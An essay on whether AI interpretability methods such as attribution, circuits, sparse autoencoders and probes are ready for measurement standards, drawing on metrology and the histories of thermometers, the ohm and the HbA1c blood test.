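# When a young science is ready for standards, and whether interpretability is

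## What it means to standardize a measurement, and what interpretability measures

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Most of its findings are claims that certain components produce an answer, or that a pattern of internal activity represents a concept. Auditors and regulators would like to rely on such claims, partly because laws such as the EU AI Act call for explanations of AI decisions, but they need some assurance that another competent person would have reached the same finding. Older sciences provide that assurance through standards, and scientists in each field had to decide whether their measurements were settled enough to write into rules.

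Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, and the company that built the model tells an auditor that the model declines people because of their repayment record and that their postcode plays no part. The auditor can partly test this by changing the postcode on a few hundred applications and checking whether the decisions change, but that covers only the applications tried. The company's claim about the model's mechanism is supposed to hold for untested applications too, and it is based on an analysis of the model's internals. To judge that analysis, the auditor would want to know exactly what the analysts measured, whether they would get the same result if they repeated the measurement, whether another team would get it too, and how large the error might be.

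### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled term for each of these. The usual reference is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, publishes with seven other organizations. One of its examples, a steel rod, can illustrate all the terms.

Suppose a buyer orders a steel rod one metre long. Steel expands as it warms, so the order gives the length at 20 °C. That length is the *measurand*, the "quantity intended to be measured". If the workshop is at 23 °C, the rod is about 0.035 mm longer than at 20 °C (for ordinary steel), and the machinist has to correct for the difference. A machinist who forgets can read the instrument perfectly and still report the wrong number, because the reading gives the length at 23 °C.

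*Repeatability* is agreement when the same person measures the same rod again with the same instrument and procedure, in the same place, over a short time. *Reproducibility* is agreement when the place, the operator and the instrument all change. The procedure may change too, and OIML recommends stating which conditions changed and which did not. Results can agree in both ways and still be wrong, as when ten workshops at 23 °C all forget the temperature correction.

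*Measurement uncertainty* is the range attached to a result, as in 1,000.02 mm, give or take 0.01 mm. It has to cover the scatter between readings and any doubt about the corrections and the reference instruments. If a saw has left the ends of the rod slightly out of parallel, its length differs from one edge to another, and an order for a given "length" leaves unclear which one the buyer meant. OIML calls this component *definitional uncertainty*. It comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand, and OIML treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. Reducing it requires a better definition, because a better instrument would still leave unclear which length to measure.

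*Traceability* means that the result connects to an agreed reference through an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations. The machinist checks the calliper against a block of known length, a calibration laboratory has checked the block against a better one, and so on back to the definition of the metre. Each link adds uncertainty. Even with a complete chain, someone may have made a mistake, or the result may not be good enough for the buyer's purpose.

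If the buyer also cares about the alloy, the laboratory needs a *reference material*, which is a sample stable and uniform enough to check a method against, such as a steel disc with a known chromium content. The laboratory runs the disc through its analyser before the rod. A disc of unknown content would show whether repeated readings agree, but the laboratory needs the known value to tell whether they are all too high. For the bank's model, the equivalent would be a network whose inner mechanism somebody already knows, perhaps because they built it in.

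### Four kinds of standard

The English word "standard" covers two things that French names separately. An *étalon* is a reference, such as the block or the disc, and a *norme* is a written rule. There are several kinds of written rules, and they require very different levels of scientific understanding.

A standard for shared terms is the least demanding kind. People can agree on what "reproducibility" will mean before they know whether anything in their field is reproducible. They can also keep using a term while experts argue about its wording, as metrologists are doing now. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) writes their vocabulary, and the minutes in its *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a proposal to redefine measurement uncertainty as the doubt about a value that remains after measuring. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the roughly 450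 who gave an opinion, two thirds favoured the change and half wanted more justification for it. The working group in charge of the vocabulary kept the old definition in its draft.

A reporting standard specifies what a laboratory must disclose about how it got its result, such as the temperature of the workshop, the instrument, the number of readings and how many it discarded. To write one, a field needs a decent guess about which circumstances affect the result, but it doesn't need to know how large the effects are or which method is best. A wrong guess does little harm, since it only adds an unnecessary line to the laboratory's form.

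Method standards need more evidence, because they require everyone to measure in one way. The evidence should show that the procedure repeats, that other laboratories reproduce its results, and that it is no worse than the procedures it will replace. It need not include a full theory of the quantity. OIML classes Rockwell hardness, a common scale for metals, as an ordinal quantity. A conventional procedure defines it, and one can rank samples by it, but differences and ratios between the numbers have no physical meaning. Engineers still find it useful, although the procedure alone defines what a hardness number means and there is no independent value to check it against.

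A performance standard adds a threshold. The rod must be within 0.05 mm of a metre, or the postcode's influence on loan decisions must stay below some figure. The measurement uncertainty must then be small compared with the margin between passing and failing. Metrologists choose an upper limit for it, called the target uncertainty, based on the intended use. If workshops can measure the rod only to within 0.1 mm, many verdicts near the limit will depend on chance. Someone also has to show that the threshold corresponds to something people care about. Metrology alone cannot show that, because a rod can be exactly one metre long and still be useless for the bridge.

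A field can be ready for a reporting standard long before it is ready for a threshold. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, allows for this by issuing lighter documents alongside its full International Standards. A Technical Specification covers work still under technical development, or work on which experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects feedback, and may later turn it into an International Standard. A Publicly Available Specification is a consensus text that ISO can publish quickly to meet an urgent market need. Technical Reports set no requirements and collect survey data, experimental results or accounts of the state of the art. Laboratories can follow a Technical Specification and auditors can cite it, knowing from its label that the method may change.

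### What the methods take in and give out

The company's model is a *neural network*, a very long calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored values called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate numbers, called *activations*, differ for every input. A language model turns text into numbers and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone with access to a model can print out every weight and activation, but they can't tell from the printout what any of those numbers are for.

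*Input attribution* takes a model, one input and one output, such as an application and its refusal, and gives each piece of the input a score. Some versions blank out a word or a field and record how much the output changes. Others use calculus to find how fast the output would change if each piece changed slightly. The analyst then claims that the scores show how much each piece contributed, for example that the missed payments counted for a lot and the postcode for almost nothing. A contribution is always relative to some alternative, such as a blank field, an average applicant or a different postcode. The scores can change with the choice of alternative, which makes input attribution a good example of definitional uncertainty. Versions that only blank out inputs never look inside the network, so they are a borderline case of interpretability.

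To find a *circuit*, the analyst picks a behaviour, a set of inputs that bring it out, and usually a matching set that does not, such as the same applications with a clean repayment record. The analyst runs the network on both sets, copies the activation of a single component from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer moves. After many such swaps, the analyst presents the small subset of components that matter as a wiring diagram. The analyst is making a causal claim that this subset carries out the behaviour and that the rest of the network could be switched off with little effect on it. Two analysts do not always draw the same diagram for the same behaviour.

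An analyst can train a *sparse autoencoder* without first choosing a behaviour to study. The analyst records a huge number of activations at one point in the network, then trains the autoencoder, a second, simpler network, to express each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list and to rebuild the original from those few. The training penalizes both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many items at once. The resulting list has thousands or even millions of items, called features. A person or another model looks at the texts on which each feature is active and gives it a name, such as "late payment". Analysts hope that each feature stands for one concept. A stronger claim, which needs its own evidence, is that the network itself uses these concepts, so that turning up the "late payment" feature would make refusals more likely.

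A *probe* is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of a network's activations with a cut-off. The analyst records the activations on labelled examples, marked as honest or dishonest for instance, and fits the classifier to them. It then returns a score for any new activation. A successful probe supports the claim that the activations contain information about the property and that a simple formula can extract it. It cannot show by itself that the network acts on that information, though people often want to claim this. In the bank's case, a probe might well recover the postcode from the activations, since the postcode was in the application, even if the postcode has no effect on any decision.

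Not all of these outputs count as measurements. OIML reserves the word for quantities and excludes *nominal properties*, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample or the order of amino acids in a protein. An attribution score and a probe's output are numbers, so they have the right form. A circuit is a list of parts and a feature's name is a label, so both are much more like the protein sequence. Such results can still be checked, and clinical laboratories report them every day. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which voting closed on 14 July 2026, adds a chapter for them. It calls the activity "examination" and supplies parallels to the terms above, including a reference examination procedure, examination uncertainty, and comparability of examination results. The company's central claim, that these components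 and not others produce refusals, is nominal. The auditor should therefore ask about its uncertainty in terms of parts wrongly included or omitted, since a margin such as ±0.01 makes no sense for a list.

### The calls for a metrology of AI

Several groups have argued that AI needs its own measurement science, though most were not writing about interpretability. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) is about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. It argues that models soon score near the top of each benchmark, while the scores reveal little about how a product will behave in use. It cites Air Canada, which a Canadian court ordered to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. No general benchmark score would have predicted that failure. The paper attributes much of the problem to who does the measuring. Galileo built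 his own telescopes, and instrument-making became a specialist trade only later. In AI, the people who study the models still build the tests, and they advance their careers more by impressive scores than by careful instruments. The paper mentions interpretability only in passing, as one of the fields that would gain from working with metrologists. Its diagnosis still applies fairly well there, since researchers who propose an interpretability method generally also choose the test it has to pass.

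*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of large AI companies and government safety institutes. It reports that current ways of assessing AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision. They are also weak in *construct validity*, which means that a test for something abstract, such as deception, may not measure it. This concern applies directly to a probe for dishonesty. The report expects better metrology to let developers and regulators use smaller safety margins, because they would know a system's risks more precisely.

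Of these, only Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpretability as a quantity. Perrier describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". If a group claims that its system is more interpretable than another, using an unvalidated metric of its own, nobody can compare the result with other studies or with next year's. Perrier lists four obstacles to doing better. The attributes people want to measure, including interpretability, are many and ill-defined. The systems change as developers retrain them. Most of what matters can only be inferred from indirect signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. And results from one context may not hold in another.

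Metrologists have started to look at this too. JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and the first need it identified was terminology that both the metrology and AI communities recognize. It also noted that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify things or examine nominal properties.

These documents describe a problem and propose work on it, but none reports an experiment in which several teams measured the same thing and compared results. They establish that measurement specialists and AI researchers see a gap, but not how wide it is for any particular method. One of Perrier's obstacles also looks smaller for interpretability than for AI in general. Companies do retrain their models, but the version an auditor examines is a fixed file of weights. Unlike two workshops measuring a steel rod, two laboratories can work on exact copies of the same network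 at the same time. If they run the same inputs, they get the same activations apart from small rounding differences. Reproducibility should therefore be unusually easy to test. If two teams with identical copies and inputs reach different explanations, the difference has to come from their methods and choices, or from a poorly defined question.

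## Thermometers: choosing a scale before anyone knew what temperature was

Eighteenth-century instrument makers had this kind of problem with thermometers. Two well-made ones in the same bath of warm water could give different readings, and nobody could say which was wrong. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs how scientists solved the problem by settling on an instrument before they had a sound theory of what it measured.

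### The problem of nomic measurement

A liquid thermometer works because most liquids expand as they warm. The maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divides the tube between the marks into a hundred equal parts. The division assumes that the liquid expands evenly, so that each degree of warming lifts it by the same amount. Chang gives readings for three liquids, in °C, which show that they cannot all do so:

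| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three agree at the ends because the maker forced them to. Nowhere in between do they agree.

Chang calls the difficulty the "problem of nomic measurement", from the Greek word for law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, describes someone who wants to know a quantity X (temperature) but can't observe it directly. They have to infer it from something they can observe, Y (the height of the liquid), using a law, X = f(Y). But to discover or test that law, they would have to know both X and Y on many occasions, and to know X they would need a thermometer they already trusted. Plotting mercury against alcohol doesn't help, because it shows only how the two liquids differ.

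One way out is to define temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows, as some philosophers have defended doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this makes the choice of standard arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists chose their standards on evidence and later replaced them with better ones.

### De Luc's mixtures

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried in 1772 to produce known temperatures without a thermometer. Equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should settle halfway between the two temperatures, and other proportions should give any other point on the scale. De Luc's scale had 80 degrees between ice and boiling, so a halfway mixture should have read 40. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury rose unevenly, by 4.6 degrees for the first five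 calculated degrees above ice and by 5.3 for the last five below boiling. It was still the best of the liquids, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

The argument assumes that water's *specific heat* is constant, meaning that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. If cold water needs more heat per degree than hot water, the mixture won't be halfway. Checking this would require measuring the warming of water degree by degree, which again takes a trustworthy thermometer.

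Theory could not settle it either. Many physicists of the time thought heat was a fluid, caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved. John Dalton argued in 1808 that water shrinks when hot and cold portions mix, which reduces its capacity for caloric, so the mixture must be warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had concluded in 1803 that the mixture must be cooler than De Luc's figure, using a version of the theory in which some caloric binds to matter and stops affecting temperature. Until someone settled the question of specific heat, Dalton wrote, "it is of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°".

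Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric in 1821 to argue for a different instrument, the air thermometer. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the free caloric in each of its molecules. Laplace argued that the pressure is P = K₁ρ²c² and the temperature T = K₂ρc², where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing one by the other gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density falls as volume rises, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, which makes an air thermometer accurate. The algebra is correct, but both formulas rely on caloric, a fluid that physicists later decided does not exist.

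### Regnault's comparability test

Henri Victor Regnault, who was measuring the properties of steam for the French government in the 1840s, set a much weaker requirement, which Chang calls *comparability*. To give true temperatures, a thermometer must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances, and all thermometers of its type must agree with one another. Regnault tested this by building thermometers of the same type that differed in some detail that should not affect the reading.

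Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. Glass also expands when heated, by an amount that depends on its composition, and mercury expands only about seven times as much, so the type of glass affects the reading. Regnault had calibrated all the thermometers to read 100 at the boiling point of water. When an air thermometer read 250 °C, mercury in crystal glass read 253.00 and mercury in ordinary glass read 250.05. At 350 °C, they read 360.50 and 354.00. If a laboratory reported 360 degrees "by mercury thermometer" without naming the glass, its readers would have been uncertain of the temperature by several degrees.

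Regnault compared two thermometers filled with air at different densities. At the freezing point, the pressure was 763 mm of mercury in one and 583 mm in the other. Up to about 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He then compared an air thermometer with one containing an acidic sulphur gas. These agreed near 100 °C but were almost three degrees apart at 320 °C, which contradicted the common belief that all gases expand by the same fraction. The standard therefore had to specify air, and Regnault decided to use nothing else above 100 °C.

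Regnault's apparatus still involved some of the old circularity. To correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes, he measured that air's temperature with a mercury thermometer, which the experiments had discredited. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and that mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers at moderate temperatures. His main argument is that Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, however the instruments produced them.

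Comparability rests on one assumption about the world, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*: a real physical property has "no more than one definite value in a given situation". Neither logic nor experiment can prove it, but we cannot make sense of an oil bath that is at 354 and 360.5 degrees at once. Regnault assumed hardly anything else about heat. De Luc had to assume both that heat is conserved and that specific heat is constant, so a bad result could have come from either assumption or from the thermometer.

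Because the test assumes so little, it may not settle which type of thermometer to use. Every type might have failed it, or several might each have passed even though their readings differed from type to type. In the second case, comparability alone would not have been enough to choose between them.

### Errors that every instrument shares

Instruments can also agree perfectly and all be wrong. If air expanded a little faster at high temperatures than at low ones, all of Regnault's air thermometers would have been off by the same amount and still passed his test. NYU's notes point out that Regnault never showed that air expands evenly. Comparing thermometers reveals an error only if the error differs between them. Regnault varied the glass and the density of the air, so his comparisons would have missed an error that came from air itself.

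Johann Gmelin's winter readings in Siberia in the 1730s show how large a shared error can be. His mercury thermometer fell to −120 °F, or about −84 °C, and he trusted it because he thought instruments were not subject to the deceptions of the senses. But the mercury had frozen, at about −39 °C, and its contraction on freezing made the reading too low. A second mercury thermometer would have frozen too. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point as −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Methods based on alcohol, air and electric current are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, and metrologists later made independent methods a requirement in their rules.

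Interpretability is especially prone to shared errors, because two laboratories that run the same software on identical copies of a model will both reproduce the software's mistakes. A test like Regnault's would change something that should not affect the explanation, such as the wording of the test inputs or the random numbers used to train a sparse autoencoder, and check whether the explanation changes.

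### Wedgwood's clay

Josiah Wedgwood, the potter, wanted to measure the heat of kilns, which is far above the boiling point of mercury. Clay shrinks permanently when fired, and it shrinks more in a hotter fire. In 1782 Wedgwood proposed using small standard pieces of clay as thermometers, with their own degrees. To convert these degrees to Fahrenheit's, he measured the expansion of a piece of silver, comparing it with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He calculated that one Wedgwood degree equaled 130 Fahrenheit degrees.

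By that conversion gold melts at 5,237 °F and cast iron at 17,977 °F. The modern figures are 1,948 °F and roughly 2,100 to 2,190 °F. Nobody knew these figures then, so Wedgwood's critics needed another reason to reject his scale. Their rival methods were to measure the expansion of platinum, heat air in a vessel of gold or platinum, measure how much ice a hot object melted, or time how long it took to cool. Each method relied on an untested assumption, such as that platinum expands evenly or that an object's specific heat stays constant. Their results for the melting point of gold varied widely, from 1,301 to 2,590 °F, but even the highest was less than half of Wedgwood's.

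Chang concludes that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. People had trouble making clay pieces that behaved like Wedgwood's, so his scale also did badly on comparability. Its link to Fahrenheit through silver was weak too, and Chang compares it to "a bridge made of three twisted planks".

The critics were right about the conversion, and their case rested on more than the number of methods that disagreed with Wedgwood. Those methods depended on different assumptions, so a single mistake was unlikely to have made all their results too low. The results were so scattered, though, that the critics could reject Wedgwood's number but not supply a good one.

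### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the way thermometry improved *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start with a standard they know is imperfect, because they have to start somewhere. They use it to make observations, some of which reveal its faults, and then correct or replace it.

The boiling point went through this process. Earlier proposals for fixed points included the freezing point of aniseed oil, from Robert Boyle, and the temperature at the bottom of a deep pit, from Edmond Halley, according to the 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica. Boiling water was much more convenient, but in the 1770s the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Royal Society appointed a committee to address the problem in 1776. People already understood that air pressure was one cause. De Luc found that dissolved air was another, after removing it from water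 by shaking a flask almost continuously for four weeks. This water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

De Luc made that discovery with a thermometer whose scale depended on the boiling point, so the imperfect standard was good enough for him to find its defect. The remedy was to hold the thermometer in the steam above the water instead of in the water, at a stated pressure and in a suitable vessel. Scientists could write instructions for this long before they could define temperature in theory. These instructions were a method standard for one point on the scale, and they came decades before anyone had settled the rest of it.

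William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, provided the theoretical definition. He based an absolute scale on the theory of heat engines, then revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. Joule and Thomson's experiments showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports. This agreement gave a reason to think that air expands nearly evenly, which comparability could not do.

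Iteration of this kind depends on records. If an observer recorded "44 degrees, alcohol", a later reader could convert the reading to the mercury or air scale, which would be impossible if the record said only "44 degrees". A rule that observers must name their instrument would have been useful from the start, even while they disagreed about which instrument was best.

Not every philosopher accepts Chang's broader conclusion that a measurement is justified by how well it fits with other measurements and theories. In *The Logic of Measurement*, Thalos (2023) distinguishes whether a quantity can be measured on a certain kind of scale from whether a particular reading is accurate, two questions that Chang's view tends to conflate. Thalos argues that the mathematical theory of measurement can answer the first question without any theory of heat. The distinction is useful even to someone who agrees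 with Chang. In the table above, mercury, alcohol and water all rise together, so they give the same ranking of two baths but different values for how much hotter one is. That evidence would have supported a standard for ranking temperatures, much like Rockwell hardness for metals, before it supported one for degrees.

### Kuhn's case for theory first

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn would have doubted that measurement could get far on so little theory. In "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961), he claimed that scientists usually accept a law first and then struggle to get numbers that fit it. He wrote that the road from law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction". Textbooks, he argued, mislead people by presenting measurements as hard facts from which scientists derive laws.

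Kuhn's example was Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. Some of the best measurements of the day contradicted it, but chemists who assumed the law were able to find and correct the faults in their techniques. A laboratory pendulum shows why theory helps. Newton's account describes an ideal pendulum, while a real one has a heavy, stretchy string and moves through air. Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that experimenters hold the theory fixed while they work out corrections for each of these differences. They stop when the numbers are in "reasonable agreement" with the theory, and what counts as reasonable depends on the field. In spectroscopy it meant agreement in the first six or eight digits, while in the theory of stellar magnitudes agreement within a factor of ten was enough.

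Regnault is a difficult case for this account. No accepted theory told him what thermometers ought to read, and the caloric theories had contradicted each other about De Luc's mixtures. He still found that mercury thermometers were unreliable at high temperatures, and the finding held after caloric theory was abandoned. A theory would have helped little in choosing between crystal and ordinary glass, whereas building a thermometer from each and heating them was enough.

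Kuhn's account of what came afterwards is stronger. Regnault could show that air thermometers agree, but it took thermodynamics to show that their equal degrees are equal steps of temperature. A field with little theory can therefore test whether its instruments are consistent and discard those that aren't, but it will have much more trouble showing that the remaining ones measure what its members have in mind. Andrich (1998), in *Theory precedes measurement*, makes a related complaint that social scientists look for models that fit whatever data they have and so lose the chance to notice anomalies. The complaint could apply to much of AI evaluation, which borrows heavily from the same statistical tradition.

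### Thermometers in AI research

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites Chang's work to argue that metrics need repeated refinement, and that the target, the metric and the instrument have to develop together. It proposes comparing test results from before a system's release with what happens afterward. If monitoring showed that AI-written code runs correctly but that users often misunderstand it, developers could add a test of legibility. This is a fair use of epistemic iteration, but the paper's summary of the physics is looser. It links the Kelvin scale to quantum mechanical properties, although Thomson derived it from heat engines. It also says little about comparability, the part of this history that evaluators could most directly copy.

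*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that many measurement scales rest on agreement between people and that AI capabilities could have such scales too. Thermometry partly supports this. People had to agree to use air and where to put zero, but agreeing on mercury in unspecified glass would not have given them consistent results above 200 °C.

*Measuring Wikipedia Article Quality in One Dimension* (2021) uses the example of Gmelin's frozen mercury to warn that instruments can give unexpected results outside their calibrated range, and notes that machine-learning models are similarly sensitive to the selection of their training data. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways in which a measurement of a language model's internals can fail and still return a plausible number. In one,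 a method that scores the contribution of individual components overstated the true figure threefold on models that apply certain internal rescaling steps in an unusual order. In another, the sign of the measured effect became erratic when the analyst swapped activations between two runs while the output being measured was already at its maximum. The paper gives a warning sign and a checking procedure for each failure. The evidence comes from four models in a single research programme, and each failure was established on only one or two of them, so it is not yet known how common these failures are.

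## The ohm and the HbA1c blood test: references agreed before the quantity was settled

Thermometer makers argued for most of a century about whether to use mercury or air. Telegraph engineers in the 1860s and diabetes doctors in the 1990s needed comparable numbers sooner than that, so both groups adopted a reference while still unsure how it related to the quantity they cared about. The British coils for the ohm turned out to have about 1.3% less resistance than their makers believed, and the American reference for the HbA1c blood test turned out to count other substances along with HbA1c. Correcting the references was a nuisance, but people could keep nearly all their earlier results.

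### Resistance in miles of wire

Electrical resistance is the degree to which a wire opposes a current. It is higher in a long or thin wire than in a short or thick one, and higher in impure copper than in pure copper. Telegraph companies measured resistance to check the wire they bought, test insulation and find faults in undersea cables, but they had no common unit. British engineers used miles of copper wire, French engineers used kilometres of iron wire and German engineers used miles of iron wire, according to *Standardisation of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, a history on the Milestones Wiki of the engineers' association IEEE. These units were also imprecise, because one maker's copper could conduct much better than another's. Charles Wheatstone proposed a foot of copper wire weighing 100 grains as a unit in 1843, and Moritz Jacobi sent copies of a standard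 wire to leading physicists in 1848, but neither proposal caught on.

Undersea cables made the problem expensive. Several of those laid in 1853 and 1854 failed, and the first Atlantic cable, laid in 1858, worked for only a month. A joint inquiry set up by the British Board of Trade and the cable company reported in 1861 that proper investigation beforehand could have prevented such failures. Resistance also affected revenue. Michael Faraday and William Thomson had shown that the resistance of a transatlantic core could limit traffic to one character every four seconds.

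Suppose a cable's core has a resistance of 10 units per mile when it leaves the factory, and the cable later breaks, leaving the core touching the sea. An engineer on shore who measures 1,200 units knows the break is about 120 miles out and can send the repair ship there. The calculation works only if the factory and the shore station use the same unit.

### The British Association's coils

In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on electrical standards at Thomson's suggestion. The cable engineer Fleeming Jenkin was its secretary, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell was a member. It had two serious proposals to consider. In 1860 the German engineer Werner von Siemens had suggested that the unit of resistance should be that of a column of pure mercury at 0 °C, one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. A laboratory could make its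 own from a good glass tube. Wilhelm Weber's "absolute" system, published in 1851, derived the electrical units from those of length, mass and time, so engineers could use a resistance in a calculation of energy or heat without a conversion factor.

The committee chose Weber's approach. The unit it produced was far too small for telegraph work, so the committee multiplied it by 10⁷, which gave a mile of ordinary telegraph wire a resistance of about 10 units. Grant and Thompson point out in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* that this size was a concession to the engineers.

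In the absolute system a resistance has the dimensions of a speed, and the committee's unit was ten million metres per second. This sounds odd, but it follows from the way Maxwell and Jenkin measured it. They spun a coil of wire about a vertical axis, with a small magnet hanging at its centre. As the coil turned through the Earth's magnetic field, a current flowed in it and pushed the magnet away from north. The Earth's field both drove the current and pulled the magnet back, so its strength cancelled out. Leaving aside some small corrections, the resistance is

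R = π²N²aω / tan θ

where N is the number of turns in the coil, a is its radius, ω is its rate of rotation and θ is the angle through which the magnet moves. N and tan θ are plain numbers, so R is a length multiplied by a rate, which is a speed. Any mistake in the radius goes straight into the answer.

Measurements of this kind were very difficult, and according to a US Bureau of Standards circular on electric units and standards, even the best had much larger errors than a comparison of two resistances. The committee therefore measured a few coils absolutely, in 1863 and 1864, and afterwards relied on copies. It had tested many alloys to see which kept a constant resistance, and chosen two parts of silver to one of platinum. In February 1865 Jenkin announced that anyone could buy a copy of the standard, with its box, for £2 10s.

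### An error of 1.35%

The committee's "BA unit" became usual in English-speaking countries, while Siemens's mercury unit remained dominant on the Continent for some years. In 1878 the American physicist Henry Rowland found that the BA unit was wrong by more than 1%, and several others soon confirmed this. Lord Rayleigh and Eleanor Sidgwick, in *On the specific resistance of mercury* (1883), put the unit at 0.9865 of its intended value.

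Telegraph engineers could work for years without noticing the error. In the cable example, if the factory's coil and the shore station's coil are both 1.35% too small, the 10 and the 1,200 are wrong by the same proportion, and dividing them still gives 120 miles. But the heat that a current produces is proportional to the resistance, so the calculated heat was wrong by the same proportion as the coil, and the committee had chosen an absolute unit for such calculations. Comparing coils could not have exposed the error because every copy had it, just as Regnault's air thermometers would all have shared any unevenness in the expansion of air, so Rowland had to make a new absolute measurement.

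Rayleigh and Sidgwick wanted people to keep using the BA unit while experimenters still disagreed about its exact value, and they wanted to tie it to Siemens's mercury. An international congress in Paris in 1881 had already similarly kept the British definition of the ohm but chosen a column of mercury to represent it, and had asked a commission to find the right length. In 1884 an international conference settled on 106 cm. Most of the best results were close to 106.3 cm, but the delegates preferred a figure whose last digit they could be sure of. They called this the "legal ohm", a name that the Bureau of Standards considers very misleading, and doubt about the length kept governments from putting it into law. Delegates of ten governments met in Chicago in 1893 and adopted 106.3 cm for the "international ohm", specifying the mass of the mercury, 14.4521 grams, instead of the width of the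 column.

The last column of this table compares each unit with the ohm as the committee had defined it. The figures for mercury follow from later measurements that the Bureau reports.

| Year | Unit | Reference | Size in absolute ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | Siemens unit | 100 cm of mercury | 0.9412 |
| 1865 | BA unit | Silver-platinum coil | 0.9865 |
| 1884 | Legal ohm | 106 cm of mercury | 0.9977 |
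| 1893 | International ohm | 106.3 cm of mercury | 1.0005 |

By the 1890s, "ohm" could refer to at least three units of different sizes. A reader who knew which one an author had used could convert the figure with a single multiplication (1,000 BA units became 986.5 ohms), but otherwise its value was uncertain by more than 1%. Owners of older coils also had instruments marked in an obsolete unit. These problems were real but modest, and the early standard had brought considerable benefits. Hunt (2020), in *Units and Standards*, writes that without agreed standards, people could hardly share accurate electrical measurements with anyone working elsewhere.

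The international ohm was still 0.05% too large, but the Bureau argued in its circular for leaving it alone. Most users would never notice the error, the few who did could convert, and continual changes to match the latest measurements would have been very inconvenient. The circular's example of a conversion comes from a test of Maxwell's theory of light, which predicts that the ratio between two systems of electrical units equals the speed of light. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey measured the ratio in 1907 and got 299,710 km per second in terms of the international ohm. Correcting for the ohm's known error raised this to 299,790, closer to the 299,850 that the circular gives for light itself. Electricians kept the international units until absolute units replaced them on 1 January 1948 (Silsbee, 1949, *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*).

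### HbA1c: several quantities under one name

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Red cells live for about 120 days, so the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous one to three months. HbA1c is the main form of this glucose-bound haemoglobin, and doctors measure it to see how well a patient's diabetes has been controlled.

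The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), a nine-year study in North America that ended in 1993, showed that the risk of damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves is closely related to HbA1c. Doctors now had grounds for setting a target, and the usual one became 7%. But a hospital could apply that target only if its test gave the same results as the trial's, and laboratories had not standardized their tests, so the same blood could give different numbers in different towns. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991) describes a College of American Pathologists survey whose results had to be sorted into three groups. Some laboratories measured HbA1c, some measured HbA1, a broader fraction that includes it, and some measured all haemoglobin with glucose attached anywhere.

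A committee of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry took this up in April 1993. NGSP's *Background* recounts that the committee recommended the DCCT's own method as an "interim reference method" while chemists worked to purify HbA1c and develop a method that measured only that. The trial's assay was imperfect, but it had produced the evidence about risk and was still being used in a follow-up study of the same patients. NGSP, originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, began carrying out the plan in 1996.

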